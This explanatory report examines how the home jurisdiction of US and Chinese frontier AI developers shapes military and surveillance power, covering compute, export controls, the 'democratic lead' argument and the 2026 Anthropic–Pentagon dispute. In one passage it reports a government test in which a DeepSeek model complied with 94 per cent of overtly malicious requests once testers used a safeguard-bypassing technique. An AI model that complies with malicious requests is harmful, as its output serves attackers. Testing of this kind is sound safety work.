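# How the home jurisdiction of frontier AI developers affects the balance of military and surveillance power

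## What is a developer's home jurisdiction, and where are the frontier developers?

Frontier models are the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. They can write, program, translate, analyse documents and images, and carry out long tasks on a computer with little supervision. Woodward and Rogoyski (2026), in *Sovereign by necessity?*, trace the most capable models to a small number of firms in the United States and China. Armies, police forces and intelligence services can use these abilities as readily as businesses can, so it may matter which government has legal authority over the firms. Some writers argue that democracies are safer if the leading developers are subject to democratic law and stay ahead. Others reply that such a lead would create its own dangers, including for the citizens of those democracies.

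### Models, compute and copies

A model consists of a very large set of numbers, called parameters or weights. During training, the developer's computers process huge quantities of text, images and other data and adjust the weights until the model performs well. Running a model, also called inference, means applying the finished weights to a user's request. Both stages use compute, meaning advanced chips and the computing work they do. Analysts usually count compute in H100-equivalents. One unit is the computing power of an H100, an AI chip from the American company Nvidia.

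Running a popular model takes compute on the same scale as developing it. *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026), from Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks the industry, estimates that OpenAI used about half of its 2025 compute for research and training and the other half for inference. An army or a police ministry that obtained a finished model would therefore still need many chips to use it widely.

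OpenAI, Anthropic and Google keep the weights of their best models on computers they control and sell access over the internet. Developers of open-weight models publish the weights, so anyone with enough compute can run and alter the models. A developer can also copy another model's abilities without having its weights, through distillation, which involves collecting the model's outputs in bulk and training a new model on them.

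### Home jurisdiction

A developer's home jurisdiction is the legal system with primary authority over it, and its home state is the state that legal system belongs to. This authority depends on where the company is incorporated and where its staff, premises and computers are. If all of these are in one country, its government can summon the managers, search the offices, fine the company or forbid an export, though the legal limits on these powers vary greatly between states. Our World in Data's *Cumulative number of large-scale AI systems by country since 2019* (2026) uses a similar rule, assigning each system to the country of the main organisation its authors work for.

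Where a developer is based is a separate question from where its data centres are. OpenAI and Anthropic rent nearly all the hardware they use from cloud companies such as Microsoft, Amazon and Google. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* distinguishes between who owns a chip, who uses it and where it is, and covers only ownership. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) adds that customers in other countries can use many of the machines remotely, so a map of data centres can mislead.

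Chinese developers use data centres in Southeast Asia on a large scale. ChinaTalk's *Remote Access Buys Six Months of AI Lead*, an analysis from a newsletter on Chinese technology, estimates that machines abroad supplied about a fifth of China's compute in November 2026. Epoch tracks overseas sites with links to Chinese tenants, and nearly all of the capacity at those sites is in three data centres in Johor, Malaysia. The operator of the two largest earns 69 per cent of its revenue from one customer, which ChinaTalk takes to be ByteDance, the owner of TikTok.

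ByteDance's home jurisdiction is China even if it trains a model in Malaysia. The executives and engineers who decide what the model is for are subject to Chinese law, and they can send the finished weights home over a cable. Malaysia has authority over the building and could seize the machines. The United States has some control over the chips through export controls, which are rules that require a government licence before goods, software or technology go to foreigners.

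American regulators now take the same view. Epoch AI noted earlier in 2026 that it was generally legal under US export rules for Chinese customers to use cloud compute outside China. In November the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the US export-control office, changed this. BIS (2026) says it wants to stop companies from avoiding the limits on chip shipments by renting compute in third countries. National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) explains that a supplier now needs a licence if it knows that a data centre anywhere will provide substantial compute to a company that is headquartered, or whose ultimate parent is headquartered, in China or another restricted country. The threshold is low, at roughly 760 H100 chips by ChinaTalk's conversion. Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026) notes that the rule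 also covers intermediaries that train models on a restricted company's behalf.

The rule also requires a licence for advanced chips going to Malaysia and four other countries. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) describes an exemption for recipients with an American parent, so neighbouring data halls in Johor can fall under different rules depending on where their occupants are headquartered. On ChinaTalk's reading, the rule does not yet cover data centres inside the United States, so a Chinese company could still rent computing power in Virginia.

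People also confuse shareholding with jurisdiction. Miller reports in *The chip war's next battleground* that Anthropic listed its shares publicly in November 2026. Foreign funds may now buy them, but this gives the funds' governments no power to give Anthropic orders. A developer's nationality also doesn't imply state ownership. Epoch's category "China" covers companies based in the People's Republic, whoever holds their shares.

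Control by a parent company is different, because a parent can direct the work. Google DeepMind is a hard case because it has its headquarters in London, where it was founded, but belongs to an American company. British law applies to its premises and much of its staff, and a British court could stop work in those offices. But Google's American management allocates DeepMind's budget and chips, so its home jurisdiction is the United States, though Britain has real but lesser authority over it. Its home jurisdiction would become Britain if Google moved the senior researchers, the compute and the power to release models there.

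Finally, users may be anywhere. GZERO Media's *AI is global, but its powerhouses aren’t* (2026) reports that people in nearly 150 countries use AI, on infrastructure that two countries largely control. Woodward and Rogoyski give an example of how this control can affect users. In June 2026 the US Commerce Department required Anthropic to obtain licences before providing its two most advanced models to any foreign person. Anthropic could not quickly tell foreign users from domestic ones, so it switched the models off for everybody, including allied governments.

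No government could do that to an open-weight model already in circulation. In July 2026 the Chinese company Moonshot AI announced Kimi K3, a 2.8-trillion-parameter model, and scheduled its full weights for publication the same month. China has authority over Moonshot, its staff and its next model, but not over a copy on a server in Brazil or Germany, where local law applies to whoever runs it. For open-weight models, home jurisdiction therefore matters most before publication, when a government can still forbid the release or use the model ahead of everyone else.

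### Developers and compute by country

A frontier developer is a company that trains frontier models or models close behind them. The table lists the main ones by home state in late 2026. It also gives the share of the world's AI compute that has gone to each country since 2022, according to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*.

| Home state | Main developers | Best models | Share of AI compute |
|---|---|---|---|
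| United States | OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta Superintelligence Labs, SpaceXAI | Mostly closed | 72% |
| China | Alibaba, Tencent, ByteDance, DeepSeek, Zhipu, Moonshot AI | Mostly open-weight | About 10% |
| France | Mistral | Some open-weight, some closed | Part of the remaining 18% |

Companies and institutes in Canada, South Korea, Japan and the United Arab Emirates also train general-purpose models. Woodward and Rogoyski call only the United States and China "producer states" and class all other countries, including France, as "dependent states" to varying degrees. That label slightly understates France's position, since it has a developer, Mistral, under its own law, though Mistral works with far less compute than the American leaders.

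The American share is still growing. The United States accounted for 78 per cent of the compute that countries acquired in the first half of 2026, according to 何 (2026), *美國獨佔全球AI算力逾七成 加速拉大與中國差距*, a Taiwanese news report on the Epoch data. China has about 18 per cent of the world's chips but a smaller share of its computing power, because it relies more on less powerful chips.

These shares count chips by location, but counting by owner gives a similar result for the United States. Epoch AI attributes 71 per cent of the world's compute at the end of 2025 to five American companies: Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle. The supply of chips depends on Taiwan. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) notes that a single Taiwanese company, TSMC, fabricates almost every leading AI chip.

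The Chinese numbers are much less certain. Federal Reserve (2026) staff treat the Chinese figures in Epoch's data on computing clusters as lower bounds, and Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners explorer* leaves out smuggled chips. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?*, from April 2026, tried to count all legal imports, smuggled chips, domestic production and machines that Chinese companies rent abroad. Its estimate is about 2.8 million H100-equivalents, which it presents as accurate only to within an order of magnitude. That would be about 16 per cent of Stanford's world total of 17.1 million, well above Epoch's 10 per cent, although the ChinaTalk and Stanford totals come from different methods. 80,000 Hours' *China’s AI runs on American chips* gives the United States roughly 16 times China's computing power, while Epoch's shares imply about seven times.

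All of these estimates put the United States far ahead of China in compute. By Epoch's median estimates, the five American developers in the table together used about 6.1 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, more than twice ChinaTalk's figure for all of China. The gap between the two countries' models is smaller than the gap in compute. In this debate, a lead is the number of months between one country's developers reaching a capability and a rival country's developers reaching it. 80,000 Hours puts the American lead over China at about six months.

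### How researchers classify the two regimes

An American lead is a democratic lead only if the United States counts as a democracy. V-Dem (Varieties of Democracy), a research project based at the University of Gothenburg, publishes the most detailed ratings of democracy. Country experts, typically five or more per question, score features such as media censorship and the impartiality of officials, and a statistical model combines their scores into indices from 0 to 1.

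*Democracy Report 2026* (Nord, Altman and colleagues, 2026) uses these data to sort states into four categories. A closed autocracy holds no multiparty elections for the executive and lacks basic freedoms of expression and association. An electoral autocracy holds such elections, but they are not sufficiently free and fair. An electoral democracy holds free and fair multiparty elections, and its citizens have a satisfactory degree of suffrage, free expression and free association. A liberal democracy also has civil liberties, equality before the law, and courts and a legislature that constrain the executive. The two autocratic categories correspond broadly to what writers on AI call authoritarian states, where citizens cannot remove their rulers in free elections and independent courts do not bind those rulers.

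The newest edition, which describes the situation at the end of 2025, classifies China as a closed autocracy and the United States as an electoral democracy. The United States lost its status as a liberal democracy in this edition, for the first time in over 50 years, but its classification has a plus sign, which means that it could still belong in the higher category within the margin of error. The four categories come from *Regimes of the World*, a typology that Lührmann and colleagues published in 2018. Nord and colleagues apply it to the new data, but V-Dem's Steering Committee does not officially endorse it. The committee does endorse the underlying liberal democracy index, on which the United States fell from 0.75 in 2024 to 0.57 in 2025, or 51st of 179 countries. The uncertainty range for 2025 is 0.51 to 0.62, so the fall is too large to dismiss as noise in the ratings.

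The largest declines are in checks on the executive, civil liberties and freedom of expression. V-Dem scores the conduct of elections only in election years, so its 2025 election scores for the United States are still based on the 2024 vote. These declines matter for AI because limits on a government's use of force and surveillance depend heavily on courts and legislatures, whose checks on the executive have weakened. The gap between the United States and China is still wide, since Chinese citizens cannot vote out their government as Americans can.

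Among the other relevant states, France, Japan, South Korea and Taiwan are rated liberal democracies, though France's rating has a minus sign to indicate uncertainty. Britain and Canada have the same rating as the United States. Malaysia is rated an electoral democracy close to the boundary with autocracy, and the United Arab Emirates is rated a closed autocracy.

### Military power and surveillance power

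Military power is a state's ability to defeat, deter or coerce other states by force, including attacks on their computer networks. Surveillance power is a state's ability to watch people, at home or abroad, and to act on what it learns. Its broadest form is mass surveillance, the collection and analysis of data on whole populations, whether or not each person is suspected of anything.

The same AI model can support both military and surveillance power. Software that sorts satellite images for an air force, for example, can be adapted to sort street-camera footage for a police ministry. But the two kinds of power need not rise together, because military power depends on how a state's systems compare with its opponent's, while domestic surveillance mostly does not. To track its own citizens, a police ministry needs the data, enough compute and freedom from courts that would stop it. A model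 some months behind the frontier may be good enough, including an open-weight model from abroad. A six-month lead could therefore shift a military balance without changing surveillance in the rival state.

Law can also separate military power from surveillance power. A state with very strong armed forces may forbid its agencies to search citizens' records without a warrant, while a militarily weak state may watch its population closely. Spying on foreigners falls somewhere between military power and domestic surveillance, because the target has its own defences and a better model can determine whether the spying succeeds.

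## What is the argument that democracies should hold the lead?

Advocates of a democratic lead want democracies to build the most capable AI first and to stay ahead of authoritarian states, above all China. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made an early case for this in "The Free World Must Prevail", a chapter of *Situational Awareness* (2024). Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, proposed a coalition of democracies in *Machines of Loving Grace* (October 2024). The White House's *America's AI Action Plan* (July 2025) made American dominance the US government's official goal. In *The Adolescence of Technology* (January 2026), Amodei pays more attention to abuse by democracies themselves than in his earlier essay. The latest version of the argument is Anthropic's policy paper *2028* (May 2026).

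### The six premises

None of these authors sets out the argument as a list, but in its strongest form it needs six premises.

| Premise | What follows if it is false |
|---|---|
| 1. Frontier AI gives its holder a large military and surveillance advantage. | It matters little for security who leads, and the competition is mainly commercial. |
| 2. The home state can direct that advantage and deny it to rivals. | AI may be powerful, but a developer's location does not decide who gets the power. |
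| 3. The lead can last long enough to matter. | Rivals catch up before the leader can turn better models into usable power. |
| 4. The advantage serves democracies in general. | The case is only a case for American power, and other democracies have no special reason to support it. |
| 5. Democracies will use the advantage with more restraint, and will remain democracies. | A lead changes who can abuse AI without reducing the abuse. |
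| 6. Pursuing the lead does not bring greater dangers. | A democratic lead may still be the better outcome, but trying to win it is a mistake. |

Critics can therefore reject the policy for very different reasons. Someone who thinks frontier models add little to an army's strength has no reason to fear a Chinese lead or want an American one. A critic who expects a race to end in war may agree that a democratic lead would be better and still oppose trying to win it.

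The more power an advocate expects frontier AI to give its holder, the more the argument depends on democratic restraint. A democratic government that abused a small advantage would do limited harm, but if the advantage is as large as Aschenbrenner expects, the harm could be permanent.

### From better models to power

The military case depends on how much AI speeds up research. Aschenbrenner expects superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any human scientist, to compress a century of progress in military technology into less than a decade. He compares the result with the Gulf War of 1991, when, by his figures, the American-led coalition was 20 to 30 years ahead in technology and lost 292 soldiers, while Iraq lost between 20,000 and 50,000. A century of progress in a decade is ten years of progress per year. At that rate, research would turn a lead of two or three years in AI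 into a lead of 20 to 30 years in weapons.

Aschenbrenner thinks that such an advantage would probably overcome even nuclear weapons, for example if better sensors located every submarine and tiny drones sabotaged missiles before launch. Amodei isn't sure that AI could defeat a nuclear deterrent, but he thinks the stakes are too high to rely on the deterrent holding.

Anthropic gives an example that doesn't depend on superintelligence. In April 2026 the company gave selected partners access to Claude Mythos Preview, a model that can find software flaws and combine them into an attack without human help. Anthropic reports that with the model's help, developers of the Firefox web browser fixed more security bugs in one month than in all of 2025. Anthropic argues that if a Chinese developer had reached this level first, the Chinese state could have used the model to penetrate American infrastructure.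 Even a lead of a few months is valuable in this case, because defenders can use the time to fix flaws.

Rulers need people to carry out repression, and some of those people will refuse to do the worst things. In making the surveillance case, Amodei and Anthropic both argue that AI could remove this limit. Aschenbrenner adds that a ruler with obedient robotic police and soldiers would no longer need to fear a coup or an uprising, so a dictatorship could become permanent.

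It is less obvious how an American lead would help people in China. *AI and nationalism are a deadly combination*, an article in the magazine *Current Affairs*, calls Amodei's argument strange because he admits that Chinese citizens are the most likely victims of Chinese AI and yet wants to help arm the United States. Amodei's essays contain a partial answer. He wants to deny the Chinese government the chips it would need for an AI-run police state, and he thinks a dominant coalition could contain authoritarian states and limit their abuses. In his 2024 essay he also suggests that democracies could use better AI to get information past the censors. These proposals concern future systems and don't address the surveillance that the Chinese police can already carry out.

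The home state benefits only if it can use its developers' models and keep rivals from getting them. Anthropic describes Chinese developers as controlled by the Communist Party, and it expects the regime that controls a model to field a new military capability within weeks. For the American side, proponents rely more on agreement. Amodei's coalition needs close cooperation between companies and governments. AGORA's *2025 AI Action Plan* (2025), an archive copy of the White House plan, proposes agreements that would give the Defense Department priority access to computing resources in a national emergency.

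Amodei would deny rivals chips and the machines that make them, which he considers the greatest bottleneck in building powerful AI. Aschenbrenner doubts that this is enough. He expects China to be able to build large data centres with its own chips and to steal the algorithms, or the finished model weights, from American companies with poor security. He argues that the United States will keep its lead only if it protects its developers much better than it did in 2024.

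The lead does not have to be permanent. Amodei argues that China is several years behind in making advanced chips in quantity, and that the decisive period for AI probably falls within those years. Anthropic argues that the lead might even grow, because more compute allows more experiments, which produce better algorithms, and better models help design their successors. An authoritarian state that entered this feedback loop first could pull away the same way, which is why proponents want to act quickly.

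### Who would benefit

Amodei called his 2024 proposal an "entente strategy", a name he took from a forthcoming paper by RAND, an American research institute. A coalition of democracies would gain a clear advantage in AI, even a temporary one, by securing its chip supply, building quickly and blocking or delaying its adversaries' access to key equipment. It would use that advantage to achieve military superiority and would share AI's benefits with countries that supported it. He compared this offer with Atoms for Peace, the American programme of the 1950s that offered other countries civilian nuclear technology. As more countries joined, the remaining opponents would eventually do better to stop competing and accept the same bargain.

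He hoped that this could lead to an "eternal 1991", a lasting version of the period after the Soviet collapse, when democracies had the upper hand. In *The AGI Entente Delusion*, the physicist Max Tegmark reports that some people privately call the strategy "hegemony" or "crush China".

The coalition is the main reason to think the lead would serve democracies in general. Anthropic points out that companies in Taiwan, South Korea, Japan, the Netherlands and the United States together created the technology in the most advanced chips. The United States therefore needs its partners' help to maintain the lead, which gives them some influence over it.

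The White House plan instead emphasizes American dominance. In its foreword, President Trump calls for "unquestioned and unchallenged global technological dominance". The introduction says that the United States "and its allies" must win, and the White House wants to turn the present advantage into an enduring alliance, but the allies are mostly customers for American chips, models and standards. The plan offers these to all countries willing to join, without requiring them to be democracies. A reader could accept the whole plan as a statement of American interests without believing that it helps democracy elsewhere.

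### What limits democracies should accept

Aschenbrenner says he prefers democracies because he trusts systems that allow experiment, competition and the correction of errors, not because he believes their values are better. He doesn't know which values are right. He also concedes that anyone who holds superintelligence will be tempted to crush opposition. He hopes Americans can rely on the wisdom of the framers of their constitution to protect against this.

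Amodei's 2026 essay is much more specific. He names four tools that could create or entrench an autocracy:

- Fully autonomous weapons, such as swarms of millions of armed drones under AI control, could defeat foreign armies and also follow individual citizens.
- AI surveillance could break into computer systems, read a whole population's communications and list everyone who disagrees with the government.
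- AI propaganda could come from a personal assistant that knows its user for years and gradually shapes the user's opinions.
- AI strategic advice, which he calls a "virtual Bismarck", could help a government or a small group to plan diplomacy, war or a seizure of power.

He argues that democracies should use AI for national defence in every way except those that would make them more like their autocratic adversaries. He regards domestic mass surveillance and mass propaganda as entirely illegitimate. He would permit autonomous weapons and AI strategic advice because they have proper uses in defending a democracy, but only with great caution and close oversight, perhaps by branches of government other than the executive. His main fear about the weapons is that a handful of people could operate a drone army without anyone else's cooperation.

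Existing law does not fully enforce this rule. For example, Amodei thinks it would probably be constitutional for the US government to record all conversations in public places. Until now no agency could have made sense of so much material, but an AI system could transcribe it and work out the loyalties of most citizens. He would support new civil liberties laws, or even a constitutional amendment, to deal with such cases.

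The rule restricts surveillance at home, while Amodei wants democratic intelligence services to use AI to "disrupt and degrade" autocracies from the inside. The rule also doesn't specify who decides when a democracy has become too much like its adversaries.

Aschenbrenner hopes that democracies will restrain themselves, but Amodei, in his 2026 essay, treats restraint as a condition that citizens and legislators have to secure, and he wants to arm democracies only within limits. He ranks democracies that are competitive in AI second on his list of threats, behind the Chinese Communist Party and ahead of AI companies, and notes that safeguards are already eroding in some of them. If citizens and legislators fail to secure restraint, his reasoning gives much less support to a democratic lead.

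### Why the proponents think a lead is safer

Proponents argue that a contest over AI is dangerous when it is close. Aschenbrenner argues that a country with a two-month lead would rush through the most hazardous stage of AI development for fear of being overtaken, while a two-year lead would let it stop for six months, or move much of its compute from improving models to making them safe.

He doubts an early treaty would hold. If a few months' lead could be decisive, each side would be tempted to break it in secret and would suspect the other of doing so. He would offer China a deal only once the United States was clearly going to win. China would get a promise of non-interference and a share of the peaceful benefits in return for accepting safety rules and limits on the spread of dangerous systems.

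Amodei describes the lead as a buffer that democracies can "spend" on building AI more carefully. Export controls would slow China, and shared laws would then restrain competition between companies within democracies. He argues that if those companies stopped building AI, authoritarian states would continue.

Anthropic adds that close competition makes governments reluctant to regulate and companies quicker to release untested models. It also argues that Chinese developers take fewer precautions, citing a test by the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a US government body. In that test, a DeepSeek model complied with 94 per cent of overtly malicious requests when testers used a common technique for getting round safeguards, compared with 8 per cent for the American models tested.

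The buffer reduces risk only if the leaders use it for caution. Export controls do not slow the competition among OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, so the safety benefit depends on domestic rules that Amodei says American policymakers have largely rejected. In September 2026 he publicly called for the industry to slow down. Aschenbrenner also admits that a country about to lose might attack first, and he expects the incentives to do so to be strong. His proposed deal is partly meant to prevent such attacks, but it comes only after the losing side already has reason to act.

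### Anthropic's two scenarios

In its 2028 paper, Anthropic presents the argument as a choice for American policymakers. It asks them to stop chip smuggling, close off Chinese access to foreign data centres and tighten controls on chipmaking equipment. It also asks them to act against distillation, which it describes as industrial espionage, and to support exports of American AI. The US rule of November 2026 on remote access to compute has since partly met the data centre request.

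In the first scenario, policymakers take these steps, and by 2028 American models are 12 to 24 months ahead of China's. The gap is growing, and China does not match the best models of 2028 until 2029 or 2030. American AI runs much of the world economy, and better cyber defences make it harder for China to keep its access to American networks. More countries want to join the leading coalition, which strengthens it further. Anthropic also expects the United States to have more leverage in talks with China about AI safety.

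In the second scenario, policymakers either do nothing more or loosen the controls. Chinese developers keep using smuggled chips, overseas data centres and distillation, and their models are only a few months behind. China then makes up for slightly weaker models by adopting them faster in its economy and armed forces. Its hackers get into important infrastructure in most countries, and its companies win customers in poorer countries with systems that are cheap and good enough.

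American models are still ahead in the second scenario, which is the one Anthropic wants to avoid. The two scenarios differ mainly in the size of the lead. Anthropic estimates the current US lead to be at least several months, which resembles the second scenario, so it is arguing for a considerably longer lead than the United States has. Anthropic also does not consider better models sufficient, since in the second scenario a country with weaker models can gain an advantage by using them more widely.

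Anthropic presents the scenarios as illustrations, but they leave out important possibilities, including the US government abusing a long lead and China responding to the controls with force. All the frontier developers in the favourable scenario are American, so the allies depend on the United States for the best models. None of the policy requests would limit what democratic governments may do with AI, although Amodei had made such limits central four months earlier.

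### The charge of commercial interest

Some critics think the argument is too convenient for the people who make it. The Decoder, a technology news site, reports that critics accuse Anthropic of stoking fears to limit competition. Quartz describes Amodei as delivering his warning from "a podium built out of venture capital". Others point to Anthropic's $200 million contract with the Pentagon and its partnerships with Palantir, a data company that helps the US immigration agency track migrants.

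The policy requests give the charge some support. Export controls weaken Anthropic's Chinese competitors, and action against distillation would stop them from making cheap copies of its models. Export promotion would bring American developers more customers. In Anthropic's favourable scenario, Chinese AI companies hardly compete for customers outside a narrow group of autocracies. That would be worth a great deal of money to Anthropic, whether or not it helped democracy.

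However, a conclusion can be true even if the people arguing for it have an interest in it, and each of the six premises can be checked. Chipmakers also have a commercial interest on the other side, because they can earn more if they are free to sell to China. Some of what Amodei says runs against his company's interest. He calls for regulation of AI developers, describes them as a threat in their own right and says that ordinary corporate governance is unlikely to be adequate. Anthropic's limits on military use later led to a dispute with the Pentagon. Amodei and his co-founders have also pledged to donate 80 per cent of their wealth, which weakens the charge of personal greed but not the charge that the company benefits.

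Amodei writes that people warned Anthropic that disagreeing with the government could bring it unfavourable treatment, but that its valuation rose more than sixfold in the year it did so. He means that a company can speak honestly and still prosper. But the rise also counts against him, because it suggests that taking these positions had not hurt Anthropic much up to January 2026.

Anthropic's commercial interest matters most where the company supplies or selects the evidence. It is both an alleged victim of distillation and a source of evidence about it, and it has reason to stress the threat from Chinese developers and the effectiveness of the controls it wants. Its claims on those points need support from sources that do not sell AI. The White House's endorsement is not independent support either, because although it sells no models, it has promised voters economic gains from American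 dominance.

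## What can a government compel from the developers on its soil?

A frontier model adds to a state's military or surveillance power only if its developer supplies it on terms that suit the army or the intelligence services. A government can buy the model, order the developer to provide it, or punish a developer that refuses. The Chinese state has broad powers to order and to punish, and no independent court can stop it from using them. The US government mostly buys models. In 2026 it also tried to punish Anthropic for keeping two limits on how the military could use the company's models, and two courts disagreed about whether the government could do so.

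### China's duty to cooperate

China's National Intelligence Law took effect in June 2017. Article 7 requires every organisation and citizen to support, assist and cooperate with national intelligence work in accordance with the law, and to keep secret what they learn about it. Article 14 allows the intelligence agencies to ask organisations and citizens for the help they need. Anyone who obstructs the agencies risks up to 15 days' detention, or prosecution in serious cases. The law doesn't mention AI, but its wording is broad enough to cover a request for a model's weights, its users' records or its engineers' time.

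Neither article specifies what a company must hand over or how far a request may go. Article 8 requires the agencies to respect the lawful rights of individuals and organisations. A company may complain about abuses to a higher state body, but not to a court independent of the Communist Party.

Scholars disagree about how much the law changed. Murray Scot Tanner, an analyst of Chinese security policy, argued in the online journal *Lawfare* in 2017 that it created an active duty to help with intelligence gathering. The Zhong Lun law firm, representing the telecoms manufacturer Huawei, told the US Federal Communications Commission in 2018 that no Chinese law allowed the government to order Huawei to plant backdoors in its equipment. Donald Clarke, a specialist in Chinese law at George Washington University, replied in 2019 that the wording hardly mattered, because nothing in the Chinese system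 would stop officials who went beyond it. Jeremy Daum of Yale Law School reads Articles 7 and 14 as a vague general duty with weak penalties, but he thinks the state's power over companies doesn't depend on this law.

Clarke and Daum interpret the text differently but agree that the government's real leverage comes from other sources. Outsiders can't measure how often the agencies ask for help or how companies respond, since Article 7 makes the requests secret.

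### Other ways to influence Chinese developers

Party organisations are one source of leverage. Party rules call for a branch in any company with at least three Party members, and company law requires the company to accommodate it. In state-owned companies, the Party committee takes part in major decisions. In private companies, which include most of the AI developers, the Party organisation's formal task is to see that the business follows the law and Party policy.

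State bodies also hold small stakes that carry special rights. In 2021 a company owned by three state entities bought 1 per cent of ByteDance's main Chinese subsidiary and gained the right to appoint one of its three directors. ByteDance says the stake has no effect on its business outside China. In 2025 Zhipu took larger investments from funds linked to several city governments.

The Chinese government also controls access to the market. Since August 2023, developers have had to pass a security assessment and register with the Cyberspace Administration of China before offering the public a generative AI service that could influence opinion. A laboratory can train a model without registering it, so the rule doesn't oblige anyone to work for the army. But a company that needs the regulator's approval for its products has a strong reason to help when another part of the state asks.

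Military-civil fusion is China's policy of removing barriers between its civilian and military industries, so that the PLA can use commercial technology and companies can profit from military research. Xi Jinping made it a national strategy in the mid-2010s and has chaired a commission on it since 2017. American officials have often described it as though it put every Chinese company at the army's disposal, but Elsa Kania and Lorand Laskai, writing for the Center for a New American Security in 2021, argued that this was a goal China had not achieved. The strategy relied largely on investment funds, contracts and joint research, and established state-owned contractors still dominated military procurement. In a war, the government could requisition civilian resources under the National Defence Mobilisation Law of 2010 instead of relying on incentives.

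Chinese companies sometimes resist. The *Financial Times* reported in 2019 that Alibaba and Tencent had refused to give their customers' loan data to a credit-scoring company backed by the central bank. Challenging the government publicly is much more dangerous. In October 2020 Jack Ma, Alibaba's founder, criticised financial regulators in a speech. Within days the authorities halted the share sale of Ant Group, the finance company he controlled, and in April 2021 they fined Alibaba 18.2 billion yuan, about $2.8 billion. Alibaba accepted the fine and expressed gratitude for the government's regulation.

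This record suggests that the Chinese state could obtain a model from any developer if it wanted the model badly enough. It gives less support to Anthropic's description of the developers as controlled by the Party, if "controlled" means that officials direct their everyday work.

### What American law allows

The US government gets most of its technology through contracts, which a company can decline. In mid-2025 the Pentagon signed agreements worth up to $200 million each with Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI (now SpaceXAI). The Pentagon and each company could negotiate how the military would use the models.

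The Defense Production Act, a law from the Korean War, lets the president require a company to accept a defence contract and fulfil it before its other orders. Wilful refusal is a crime punishable by up to a year in prison. Congress had goods such as steel and aircraft engines in mind. An official could plausibly use the act to put the Pentagon ahead of an AI developer's other customers, but it is much less clear that he could demand a model without the developer's usual restrictions or order the developer to retrain it. Regulations under the act allow a company to reject an order if the buyer will not meet the company's regular terms of sale, and the courts have not settled whether a policy on the use of an AI model counts as such a term.

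In 2016, a court ordered Apple to write software that would help the FBI unlock a dead attacker's iPhone. Apple challenged the order, and the FBI dropped the case after finding another way in, so the case never settled whether the government can make a company's programmers work for it. American agencies can demand communications data through secret orders, but companies can contest them before a judge.

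A government can also exclude a developer from its contracts. Ordinary suspension or debarment keeps out contractors that have committed fraud or performed badly, and it gives them a chance to respond. A supply-chain risk designation is quicker. It also affects more companies, because other contractors may have to remove the supplier's products from their government work. Two US laws allow such a designation, and the Pentagon used both against Anthropic. Section 3252 of Title 10 of the US Code applies only to the Pentagon and dates from when Congress worried about malicious code in imported technology. The Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 (FASCSA) covers the whole federal government.

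### How the Anthropic dispute began

Anthropic was a willing defence supplier. Judge Rita Lin describes the relationship in the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), mostly from undisputed facts. American intelligence and defence agencies had used Anthropic's Claude models since 2024. The Pentagon had used a special version, Claude Gov, since March 2025, and gave the company a Top Secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting.

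Anthropic's policy for military customers allowed them to analyze foreign intelligence and conduct offensive cyber operations. It prohibited two uses, mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. These prohibitions were purely contractual. Anthropic could not see what the Pentagon asked Claude Gov to do, and it could not alter or switch off a model once the Pentagon was running it.

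In autumn 2025 the Pentagon wanted to put Claude on GenAI.mil, its internal AI platform, and demanded an all-lawful-uses clause, which lets the government use a model for anything the law permits, regardless of the developer's own policy. Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept the two prohibitions. Amodei and Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering, exchanged drafts from December until early March.

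On 9 January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth issued a memorandum requiring the "any lawful use" clause in every Pentagon contract for AI services. Later that month Amodei published *The Adolescence of Technology*, which called for firm limits on AI abuses within democracies, and newspapers began to report on the negotiations.

Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February. He praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called Anthropic's concerns understandable, but gave the company until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept all lawful uses. If it refused, he would designate it a supply-chain risk, or he might instead use the Defense Production Act to compel it to provide Claude without the restrictions. These threats are hard to reconcile, since the first treats Anthropic as a danger to national security and the second treats it as essential.

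Amodei refused publicly on 26 February, writing that Anthropic could not "in good conscience" give the Pentagon the access it wanted. The next afternoon President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, but gave the Pentagon and others already using it six months to make the transition. He threatened civil and criminal consequences if the company did not help with the transition. About an hour later Hegseth announced that no company doing business with the military could conduct "any commercial activity" with Anthropic. The Treasury, the State Department and other agencies soon began removing Claude.

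On 3 March Hegseth signed formal determinations under both laws, citing as their basis a four-page memorandum by Michael dated the day before. But the negotiations continued, and on 4 March Michael emailed Amodei that they were "very close".

### What OpenAI, Google and xAI accepted

OpenAI made a deal with the Pentagon hours after the government acted against Anthropic, as Huamani reports in *Judge* (2026). OpenAI published parts of the agreement. According to OpenAI, the Pentagon may use its models for all lawful purposes, and the contract refers to existing laws and policies on surveillance and autonomous weapons. OpenAI runs the models in the cloud with its own safety filters. After public criticism, it added a term against the intentional domestic surveillance of Americans. Amodei called the safeguards "safety theater" in an internal memo that later leaked.

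The Information, a technology news site, reported in April 2026 that Google had accepted similar terms for classified work. The agreement allows any lawful government purpose. It states that the system is not intended for domestic mass surveillance, or for autonomous weapons without appropriate human oversight, but it gives Google no right to veto lawful government decisions. Press reports in February said that xAI had agreed to all lawful uses on classified systems, and they mentioned no comparable exceptions.

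Anthropic's prohibitions would have applied even where the law permits mass surveillance or autonomous weapons. A contract term that refers to existing law adds little in those cases. OpenAI's published terms may still be useful, because a company that runs its own filters can detect forbidden uses, which Anthropic could not do with Claude Gov. But outsiders have seen only parts of these contracts and cannot check how the Pentagon applies them.

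### The Pentagon's case

The Pentagon argues that an elected government should decide how to use lawful military tools. Congress and the courts set limits on the armed forces, and voters can replace the president, but they have no such control over Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive. If every supplier could impose its own rules, the way an operation is carried out might depend on which company had won a software contract, and commanders would have to keep track of each company's policy.

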